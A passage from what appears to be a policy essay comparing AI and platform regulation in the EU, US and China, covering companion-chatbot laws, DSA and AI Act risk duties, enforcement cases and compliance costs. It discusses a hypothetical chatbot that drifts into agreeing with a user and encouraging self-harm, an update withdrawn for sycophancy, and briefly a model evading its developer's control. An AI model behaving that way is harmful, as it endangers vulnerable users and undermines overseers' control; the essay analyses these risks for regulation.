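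Labels are least dependable for models that people run themselves. Stable Diffusion came with a watermark that users could switch off by deleting a line of code. A law could still require large commercial services to label their output. But if most generated pictures carry a label, viewers may become more likely to trust an unlabelled fake. A label also does little for the person in a fake intimate picture, who suffers much of the harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

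### Companion chatbots and their exemptions

A companion app that never searches the web or shares users' content can fall outside the main duties of both the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was written specifically for companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) highlights injured users' right to sue for potentially large damages.

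*CA SB243*, on LegiScan, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law firm ZwillGen stresses the word "capable". A chatbot need not be designed for companionship to qualify, so the law probably covers most general-purpose language models on the market. California thus avoided the problem that ChatGPT had caused for the first draft of the AI Act.

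Such a broad definition needs a list of exclusions. SB 243 exempts bots "used only for" customer service, productivity and similar purposes, and video game characters whose replies are limited to the game. Skadden also lists an exemption for stand-alone consumer devices that don't sustain relationships or provoke emotional responses. The word "only" could cause trouble. An office assistant is exempt while employees use it for work, but if one of them begins to confide in it, its operator may be running a companion chatbot without having changed the product.

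New York had passed a narrower law earlier in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that New York's definition, unlike California's, refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and to start emotional conversations unprompted. The narrower definition gives developers more certainty, but it also shows them which features to remove to avoid the law, even though a lonely user could still become attached to a chatbot that never starts a conversation.

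In early 2026 the argument over exemptions moved to other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The bills had a similar structure, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude popular chatbots from Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, and limited when a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill would require this only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age.

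Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Campaigners saw a coordinated effort by the industry to establish weak rules before stronger ones could pass. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill. It also objected to the wording of the Hawaii bill, which it thought could push companies to check ages or collect more data. As of mid-March the bills were at different stages, and Colorado's legislators might still remove the exemptions, according to one of Transformer's sources.

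The exemption for built-in chatbots would create the reverse of the British gap. UK platform law had more control over Grok on X than over the standalone app, whereas these bills would regulate a standalone chatbot and exempt the same one inside a social network. A teenager in distress could have an identical conversation with either. Legislators have reason to exempt a shopping site's help window, but California's exclusions already do so based on the bot's purpose. An exemption based on where the chatbot sits favors companies that own large apps, and it would let a developer avoid the law by placing its companion inside a game or a messaging service.

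ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots as of August 2026. ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, objects that many of them copy age checks, vague definitions of harm and ideas about addiction from social media laws. A bill written only for chatbots can therefore still contain platform law. The criticism is fair where legislators have assumed that a conversation works like an endless feed. It is weaker against a duty such as California's suicide procedure, which responds to something that happens within the conversation.

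Congress is also considering rules. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced the GUARD Act in May, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages and state that they aren't human. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also calls for federal rules for minors, including a ban on game-like rewards and a procedure for conversations about self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* finds a broader strategy in that document. Google proposes a new regulator for the most advanced models and would leave most of the familiar harms to existing law, so how a harm is classified would largely determine how much new regulation it received.

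### Definitions from the wrong kind of AI

Some bills also impose duties that do not suit every kind of AI they cover. Wang and colleagues give the example of New Mexico's House Bill 60, which defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content but would require companies to disclose the owners of their datasets and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank could disclose both for a program that scores loan applications from income, debts and payment history. A chatbot's developer could not give a comparable list for a paragraph of text, because billions of parameters contribute to each word and the training data came from a vast number of sources.

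New York's bill A6453-B, which also covered distilled models, has the opposite fault. Its general definition of AI refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, which suggests older, single-purpose systems, but its provisions on the theft of model weights are plainly about generative ones. This probably matters less than the mismatch in New Mexico, which was in the duty itself and could have left a developer unable to comply. The New York bill's main duties depended on a separate definition of a frontier model, based on compute and cost, so the vague general definition didn't determine who had to comply.

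### China's narrow measures

China has regulated AI through a series of short measures, each for a particular kind of service. In 2021 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for recommendation algorithms that let users switch off personalized recommendations. In November 2022, days before ChatGPT appeared, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", a term that covers most generated text, pictures, sound and video. It published interim measures for public generative AI services in July 2023 and detailed labelling rules in 2025. That December it proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

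The 2023 measures settle two questions that Western courts and regulators are still working out. They give the company behind a generative service the responsibilities of a content producer, so it can't present itself as an intermediary for what its model writes. They also create a removal duty for generated content, under which a company that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, correct the model, for example with further training, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft set a three-month deadline for the correction, but the final version dropped it. Research and industrial uses that don't serve the public are exempt.

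In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri argues for treating generative AI services as a category of their own. He regards them as the next stage of a development that began with search engines and social networks. All three use algorithms to decide what people read, and a few global companies control them. A chatbot can go further than a news feed by writing a separate account of events for each user. Abiri therefore thinks regulation should aim for media institutions that people trust and that deserve it, which requires more than reducing measurable risks. He would consider changing liability shields, increasing competition, imposing duties of loyalty to users and giving local groups a role in setting content rules. He finds the EU's Digital Services Act better suited to this purpose than its AI Act.

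He has since contrasted the AI Act with the Chinese measures, which deal with public information and leave most other uses of AI alone. Chinese regulators can revise one measure without reopening a comprehensive law. He doesn't endorse the Chinese government's aims, which include keeping public discussion in line with the Communist Party, but he believes democracies could borrow the structure.

Other countries may find it hard to match China's speed. The Cyberspace Administration can issue a measure without winning a vote in an elected parliament or facing courts that might strike it down for restricting speech. Ohm wanted narrow laws because they would send decisions back to legislators, whereas China's narrow rules leave most decisions to an agency. Abiri also focuses on the measures' design more than their results, and the censorship they require makes it hard to tell whether they have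 made Chinese users better informed.

Abiri's case for treating chatbots as media is stronger. A compute threshold can't show whether a chatbot describes an election fairly, while the DSA at least makes large services examine their effects on public debate. But many uses of a general-purpose model, such as writing software or designing a protein, have no audience. Abiri accepts that risk regulation works well for national security, public health and biased algorithms, so he doesn't need media law to cover everything. Fake intimate pictures don't fit neatly into either category, because they can harm the person in them before they reach the public.

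## Risk assessment of the service and of the model

The EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), and its AI Act both require certain companies to identify and reduce "systemic risks". The DSA requires a company to examine a service that the public already uses, while the AI Act requires it to examine a model, which may not have any users yet. A chatbot can come under both sets of duties, only one, or neither.

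### Two kinds of systemic risk

*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) treats the two regimes as versions of one regulatory model, because both leave companies to assess their own risks and make the Commission the only supervisor. The regimes are less alike in their details.

| | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
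| **Trigger** | The Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly EU users | A general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, or the Commission designates it |
| **What the company assesses** | The design, functioning and use of the service and related systems, including algorithms | The model, and risks from its development, release or use |
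| **Harms that count** | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the risk is specific to the most capable models |
| **What the company must do** | Assess risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact; take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures; publish reports | Test the model, including with adversarial prompts; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and attack |
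| **Who checks** | Independent auditors every year, then the Commission; outside researchers can request data | The Commission's AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel |
| **Maximum fine** | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, observes that the DSA lists harms without defining systemic risk. The AI Act defines the term, and Calvet-Bademunt and Barata quote the definition in full. Much of it is broad, but it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer could argue that a danger doesn't count if small models also pose it, even if people have died from it.

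A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives developers more detail. It names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also look for other systemic risks. Apart from manipulation, the four named risks have little to do with the daily business of a social network, and most of the harms the DSA covers are not ones that testing a model for weapons risks would address.

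### When one assessment counts for both laws

The AI Act's drafters expected some overlap and addressed it in the preamble. Under *Recital 118*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk rules. Regulators should then presume that the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" are fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge in the model.

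The presumption helps only if the DSA's top tier covers the service, so a developer whose model runs in smaller apps gains nothing from it. Some of the AI Act's duties, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft, have no clear counterpart in the DSA's risk rules and should still apply. The presumption also does not work in reverse, so a company that has tested its model thoroughly under the AI Act must still assess the service under the DSA.

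The exception for uncovered risks is harder to apply. If someone used ChatGPT to plan the release of a pathogen, the DSA's references to public health and public security might cover the danger. They would hardly cover a model that evaded its developer's control before launch. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT provides little information about what those companies do with them. The recital applies "to the extent that" a model is embedded in the designated service, so the presumption is best read as not extending to the model's other uses.

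Reed and colleagues point out that developers know a model's limitations but not how others will use it, while the companies that adapt it know more about its use and less about its faults. A platform that licenses a model from another company could assess its own service carefully without learning anything about how the model was trained, so it would be odd if that assessment excused the developer from testing the model.

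Companies also cannot rely on the presumption as they could on an article of the Act, because it appears in a recital and Article 55 contains no such exemption. Recitals guide judges in interpreting EU law, but they have no binding force of their own and cannot override the articles.

Recital 119 describes the web-searching chatbot as a possible form of search engine. It adds that AI systems can be intermediary services, or parts of them, and that the DSA should apply to them in a technology-neutral way. Under Recital 120, which connects the labelling rules to the DSA, the marks that generators put in their output should help large platforms find synthetic content and reduce the risks it creates, particularly for elections. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the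 year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform, so the figure doesn't show how much the labels missed.

### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a chatbot runs on a model above the compute threshold, searches the web and has 60 million monthly users in the EU. One user talks to it every night for weeks about feeling hopeless. At first the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, but it gradually begins to agree with the user and encourage thoughts of self-harm.

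Under Article 55, the developer would begin testing the model before release. Evaluators would write test conversations about self-harm and suicide, have clinicians decide what a safe answer looks like, and measure how often the model fails. The tests would need to include long conversations, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as an exchange went on. The developer would then train the model to respond better and test it again, including on conversations not used in training. After release, the developer would monitor for failures and report serious incidents. The code of practice allows ten days for a first report if the model was involved in a death.

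The developer might object that Article 55 doesn't cover this harm, because small chatbots can encourage self-harm too and the risk may therefore not be specific to high-impact capabilities. The best answer is that a more capable model can be more persuasive and sustain a relationship for longer, which brings the case close to the code's category of harmful manipulation. That argument may work, but it is unnecessary under the DSA, because Article 34 expressly covers serious harm to a person's mental well-being. It is uncertain, though, whether ordinary conversation is part of a service that the Commission designated as a search engine.

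If it does, the company also has to look at everything around the model. In Verfassungsblog, Bassini and Palumbo suggest contacting emergency services when a user is at risk, in addition to warnings and interruptions. The company would have to check that a crisis number works in the user's country and appears in the right language. It might also reconsider a memory feature that brings up the previous night's conversation, or notifications meant to bring a distressed user back. For minors, Article 35 specifically mentions age verification, parental controls and tools for getting support.

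The scale of a service affects which safeguards make sense. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, a service with 45 million weekly users would have 67,500 such users each week. If the model gave a harmful answer to 1 percent of them, it would harm or endanger 675 people a week, but a laboratory test could easily miss a failure that rare.

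Even an accurate classifier can flag more people by mistake than correctly. If it found 90 percent of those 67,500 people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 61,000 people correctly and 449,000 by mistake, so only about one flagged user in eight would be at risk. Showing the other seven a helpline number does little damage. Calling an ambulance for them would be intrusive and would overwhelm the emergency services, so the company would need a much stricter test, and probably a human reviewer, before doing so. Cutting off the conversation could also leave someone alone in a crisis. Article 35 requires companies to consider such effects on users' rights when they choose a measure.

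Assessing only the service or only the model is not enough. A crisis message on the screen is little use if the model keeps encouraging the user, and a well-trained model may still fail inside a product designed to prolong conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too eager to agree with people. The company's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. The DSA now requires a separate assessment before the launch of any update likely to have a critical impact on a designated service's risks.

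### Popular services and powerful models

The two laws measure different things, so a company can exceed one threshold without the other.

| | Model below 10²⁵ operations | Model above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Designated service with at least 45 million EU users** | DSA risk duties for the service; at most basic AI Act duties for the model, such as documentation | Both sets of risk duties, subject to the presumption in Recital 118 |
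| **Service with fewer EU users** | Neither set of risk duties | AI Act risk duties for the model only |

A social network that installs a small image generator has to assess whether people will use it to make fake intimate pictures, and take measures against that. The generator's developer has no duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to test for the same risk, although its model may reach more people through that one network than many larger models do. The network can add filters or choose another generator, but it may have to find the model's faults itself.

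A new frontier model that a few hundred biotechnology companies use belongs in the bottom right. Its developer must test whether it could help someone make a weapon, even with so few customers, because one customer might be enough to cause the harm. But if one customer turns the model into a companion app with two million users, Article 55 doesn't require that customer to add warnings or crisis contacts. The developer must consider how people will use the model but doesn't control the app.

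A companion app with few users and a small model falls outside both sets of risk duties, but other EU rules still apply. The AI Act bans systems of any size that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability in ways that distort their behavior and cause significant harm. From December 9, 2026, new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognized psychological harm. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. These rules prohibit particular conduct or compensate victims afterwards, but they don't require a small developer to look for risks every year.

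The boundaries between the four groups are also less firm than they appear in the table. Even with 60 million users, a companion app stays in the bottom row if it is neither a platform nor a search engine. The compute threshold is only a presumption, and a service could replace a large model with a small one that another company distilled from it. That might move the service to the left-hand column with hardly any noticeable difference for users.

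### What the DSA's assessments have achieved

The first designated companies had to assess their risks in the summer of 2023, but most of the reports became public only in November 2024, after the first audits. OpenAI's duties begin in January 2027. If it follows a similar timetable, the public may not see its first assessment until spring 2028, when the models it describes will probably be obsolete.

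In the reports, companies have at least had to write down risks they might not have discussed in public. In the 2025 round, most treated AI as an emerging threat. Scott and Jahangir found that by 2026 companies included AI in their assessments of every kind of harm, and that Google had added risks of suicide and self-harm and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't address whether companies keep their users safe. X acknowledged in its report that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, yet treated this mostly as a problem of pictures made elsewhere. By then, the Commission had been investigating X over Grok for months.

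Independent auditors can contradict a company but cannot make it change. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Regulators have been slow to explain what a good assessment looks like. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly report on the main systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that officials presented the first edition, in November 2025, as a summary of what companies and outside groups had already said. The second, in July 2026, drew on assessments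 of 23 platforms and two search engines. It mentions concerns about chatbots' effects on children's mental health, but again calls no measure "best" or even "good" practice and does not assess whether anyone complied with the law. Companies therefore cannot learn from either report whether their crisis warnings are adequate.

The Commission's first fine under the DSA was for transparency failures, not for risk assessment. On December 5, 2025, two years after opening formal proceedings, it fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams, and that its advertising archive was hard for researchers to use. The third breach was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The last two breaches also matter for risk assessment because outsiders need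 ads and data to check a company's account of its own risks.

On May 28, 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. Spielwarenmesse's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* reports that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own marketplace, and had greatly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission could show this because it had independent evidence. According to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln*, customs and market surveillance authorities had found high rates of non-compliance among the products they tested.

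In July the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the company had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. AliExpress said it would appeal, according to DW. In October the Commission accepted Temu's action plan, which includes a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) adds that Temu must produce an interim assessment of the six months to November 30, 2026. There will be little evidence before then on whether the fine made shoppers safer.

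Two more recent cases are closer to generative AI. In November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the concern is the feed repeatedly recommending similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image, to people who have watched them before. No single video has to be illegal or even harmful. A chatbot that reinforces a user's despair over several weeks poses much the same problem, and a notice about one message would do little to solve it.

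On December 3, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU saw billions of times. Evidence suggested that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest these findings, but if they are right, it identified the problem every year without doing enough about it. The Commission took more than two and a half years from opening the case to reach this preliminary view.

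Grok is the most direct test of the DSA's risk rules on generative AI. Vergnolle writes that people used it to make at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that were spread on X, an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. Vergnolle argues that the existing risk rules should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of what it has. The question is fair for X, which had been subject to the DSA's top tier of duties since 2023. But better enforcement of the same duties would not have helped with a standalone generator that the Commission had never designated.

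### Whether the duties suit generative services

The best argument for extending DSA-style risk duties to generative services is that these duties avoid the difficulties that weaken shields and takedowns. They can apply whether the user or the model wrote an answer, and whether or not a copy remains to delete. Lorente and Gardhouse compare ChatGPT with designated search engines and platforms and find similarly serious concerns in all four of the DSA's categories of harm. Some of those concerns arise only from the finished product. ChatGPT's choice of sources can affect how many people visit news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI will have to assess this effect because the DSA names media pluralism as an interest to protect. A test of the model alone would miss the effect of ChatGPT's search suppliers and agreements with publishers.

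Critics object that the duties are too vague for companies to know when they have done enough. Palumbo argues that the vagueness may even be unconstitutional. Under the EU treaties, legislators must make the essential political choices themselves, but terms such as "civic discourse" leave those choices to companies and the Commission. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata fear that this power will restrict speech, especially since the Commission is a political body. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, had wanted an investigation into how X handled the Israel-Hamas conflict, and that the DSA investigations he sought soon followed.

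This objection is serious for a chatbot's answers about a war or an election, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. It is much weaker for self-harm, because hardly anyone defends a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm. There, the Commission would mainly have to decide which safeguards work and how many errors are acceptable. Legislators could narrow the vaguest categories for generative services and keep the clearer ones.

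More evidence supports the complaint about paperwork. Meta apparently reported the same risk for four years, and Pornhub has failed the same part of its audit twice. Yet the Temu case shows that a written assessment can be useful when a regulator has something to compare it with. Without Temu's own report, the Commission could have shown that the company sold unsafe products, but not that it had misjudged how often.

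People outside the company could test a chatbot by writing and running a large set of conversations with it. Regulators could repeat these tests after each major update, in several languages and with accounts registered to minors, and publish how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to offer help. Researchers already have a right under the DSA to publicly accessible data on a designated service, but this is less useful for a chatbot than for a social network because most conversations are private. Approved researchers can also request other data to study systemic risk. They could ask OpenAI how often its safeguards activate and what users do next, without reading anyone's messages.

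## What inconsistent rules cost

A company whose chatbot comes under both the DSA and the AI Act may have to assess the same risk twice, unless the recital that lets a single assessment count for both laws applies to it. Companies complain most about this duplicated work, and it is the easiest effect of inconsistent rules to express in money. Inconsistent rules can cause three other problems. Statutes can leave a harm uncovered, as they did in Britain with fake pictures from the standalone version of Grok. A company may not know which law applies to it. One regulator may also demand what another forbids, or each may leave a problem to the other. Gaps in the law mostly harm the public, so studies of companies' compliance costs leave that harm out.

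### Duplicated work

Suppose that complying with one regime costs a company an amount F, that n regimes cover its product, and that it can reuse a share s of the work for each further regime. It pays the full amount once and the fraction 1 − s for each of the others:

total cost = F × (1 + (n − 1)(1 − s))

The table applies this to a developer that faces four regimes at €200,000 each. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

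| Share of work reused | Total cost | Share of a €2 million turnover | Share of a €200 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €800,000 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Half | €500,000 | 25% | 0.25% |
| Three-quarters | €350,000 | 17.5% | 0.175% |

If this developer can't reuse any work, four regimes cost it €600,000 more than one. Reusing three-quarters of the work saves €450,000, or three-quarters of that extra cost. However many regimes there are, reusing a share s of the work saves the same share of the extra cost. Aligning four laws can therefore save a company most of what merging them would, without removing any duty. Repealing one of the four without aligning the rest would save only €200,000.

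The last column shows why small companies object more. A large company's product is probably more complicated and costs more to assess, but the cost is rarely a hundred times higher.

Small differences between rules affect how much compliance work a company can reuse. Suppose thieves copy users' conversations from a companion chatbot. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the company has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. If the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers the company, it must also send a different authority a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Since September 2026, a third law has required manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours. The company may have to report the same theft on several forms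 to several offices while its engineers are still working out what happened.

The formula doesn't account for some pairs of laws having more in common than others. It also leaves out that a company can sometimes follow the strictest rule everywhere and pay for only one compliance program, though this doesn't work if one law requires the company to keep conversations as evidence and another requires it to delete them.

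### The dispute over the AI Act

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced the best-known estimate of what an AI law costs in a study for the European Commission. They added up the cost of meeting each proposed requirement, such as documentation and human oversight, for a typical AI system that cost about €170,000 to develop. The total was about 17 percent of the development cost. The Commission published the study on April 21, 2021, the day it proposed the AI Act, and the legal news service DataGuidance described the result in a headline as 17 percent of "total AI investment costs".

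That summer the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used the percentage to estimate a total cost for the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that the act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. He calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits.

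CEPS objected that Mueller had misused its figures. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total, but that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17 percent figure to all investment in AI. That figure was also an upper limit, for a company that had done none of the required work before. Most developers already check whether their systems are accurate, for example, so the law would not add the full cost of those checks.

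The first correction alone reduces Mueller's total to about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion over five years, because the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. That range still includes the cost of work that companies did anyway.

Mueller defended his €400,000 figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He said it included a quality management system, the documented procedures that the developer of a high-risk system must have, and that the dispute was about how many systems would count as high-risk. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, so including them would be "misleading". CEPS had estimated that a new quality system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller's figure looks like the sum of the higher setup estimate and one year of maintenance.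 A company with no quality system could face a bill of that size, but it could use the same system for its next product.

Mueller was right that the high-risk share matters, and CEPS accepted that researchers could challenge its 10 percent. That is a reason to test other percentages rather than apply the full cost to every AI project in Europe. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticized both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's. They studied costs for individual enterprises and left the total for the economy until later. Their approach is more useful for judging duplication, which depends on whether a company can reuse a particular document.

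Despite the criticism, the total reappeared years later in the headline of an opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, expected costs of a similar order of magnitude, starting at about €200,000 a year for smaller companies. It attributed these costs partly to some 35 planned technical standards, each of which could take six to twelve months to implement. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimated that the AI Act as a whole would cost €3.3 billion a year. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the association also counted nearly 40 new EU technology regulations in six years,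 some with overlapping requirements.

All these figures are forecasts, and several come from groups that wanted a lighter law. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so companies cannot yet report what a full year of compliance cost them. More importantly, the figures cover only one law, so they give a rough value for F but none for s. Without s, they can't show how much of the burden comes from inconsistency and how much from having rules at all.

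### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's main attempt to reduce overlap is the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed on November 19, 2025, to amend many digital laws at once. The proposal followed a promise to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least a quarter. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as two proposals, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. As of December 2026, the AI part is law and the data part is still under negotiation.

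The AI part mostly postpones duties. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws moved to August 2028. Postponement saves companies money but does not make the laws more consistent with each other. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the Parliament insisted on fixed ones. Fixed dates make planning easier, although they may arrive before the standards do.

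The data part does more to align the rules. The Commission proposed one EU reporting point for personal data breaches and cybersecurity incidents. The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require notice to regulators only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk. It would also repeal most of a 2019 regulation on how platforms treat business customers, because the DSA has made much of it redundant.

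Member states agreed their position on this part on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position includes a new approach to incident reporting. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the Council decided to keep the existing legal definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Member states must still reach a deal with the Parliament.

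Simplifying a law can change what it protects. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from "more substantive recalibration of safeguards". A shared form is administrative simplification, since the authorities still receive the same facts. Narrowing the definition of personal data also reduces companies' paperwork, but people lose rights over some of the information about them.

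The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a higher initial estimate of up to €6.055 billion in the supporting documents. The EU has about 33 million businesses, so €5 billion is an average of roughly €150 each over the period, though companies with many digital duties would presumably save far more than a bakery.

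The European Commission also advertised savings of up to €150 billion a year from European Business Wallets, digital tools for identifying companies and exchanging official documents, assuming every company adopts one. This annual figure is thirty times the other figure, but it has little to do with whether AI and platform laws agree.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission proposed substantive changes without a comprehensive impact assessment. It calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" because negative effects could outweigh the savings. The criticism of one-sidedness is convincing. A company's saving from sending fewer breach notices is easy to calculate, but the estimate leaves out the cost of breaches that regulators never hear about.

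The DSA separately required the Commission to report by November 2025 on how the act interacts with other EU laws and how it applies to the largest services. Article 2 leaves copyright, consumer, data protection and audiovisual law in place alongside the DSA, so a video platform that shows advertisements to teenagers can owe duties under several of these laws for the same screen. The report appeared in the same month as the Omnibus. That month the Commission also opened the Digital Fitness Check, a consultation on the cumulative effect of its digital laws, so it was still collecting evidence on the combined burden when it announced how much it expected to save.

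### The American patchwork

In the United States, inconsistent rules often come from the states. A chatbot company with users in California, New York and Oregon must deal with three statutes on companion chatbots, with different definitions and exemptions. President Trump has argued that letting states add their own rules is too risky in the race with China. Opponents answer that Congress has passed little to replace the state laws that would be lost.

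Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order instead. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened some states' federal grants, including money for broadband. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. By June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

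In July the Trump administration proposed action against state AI laws on ideological grounds, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had earlier promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. That summer the EU used its AI omnibus to ban nudification apps in all 27 member states.

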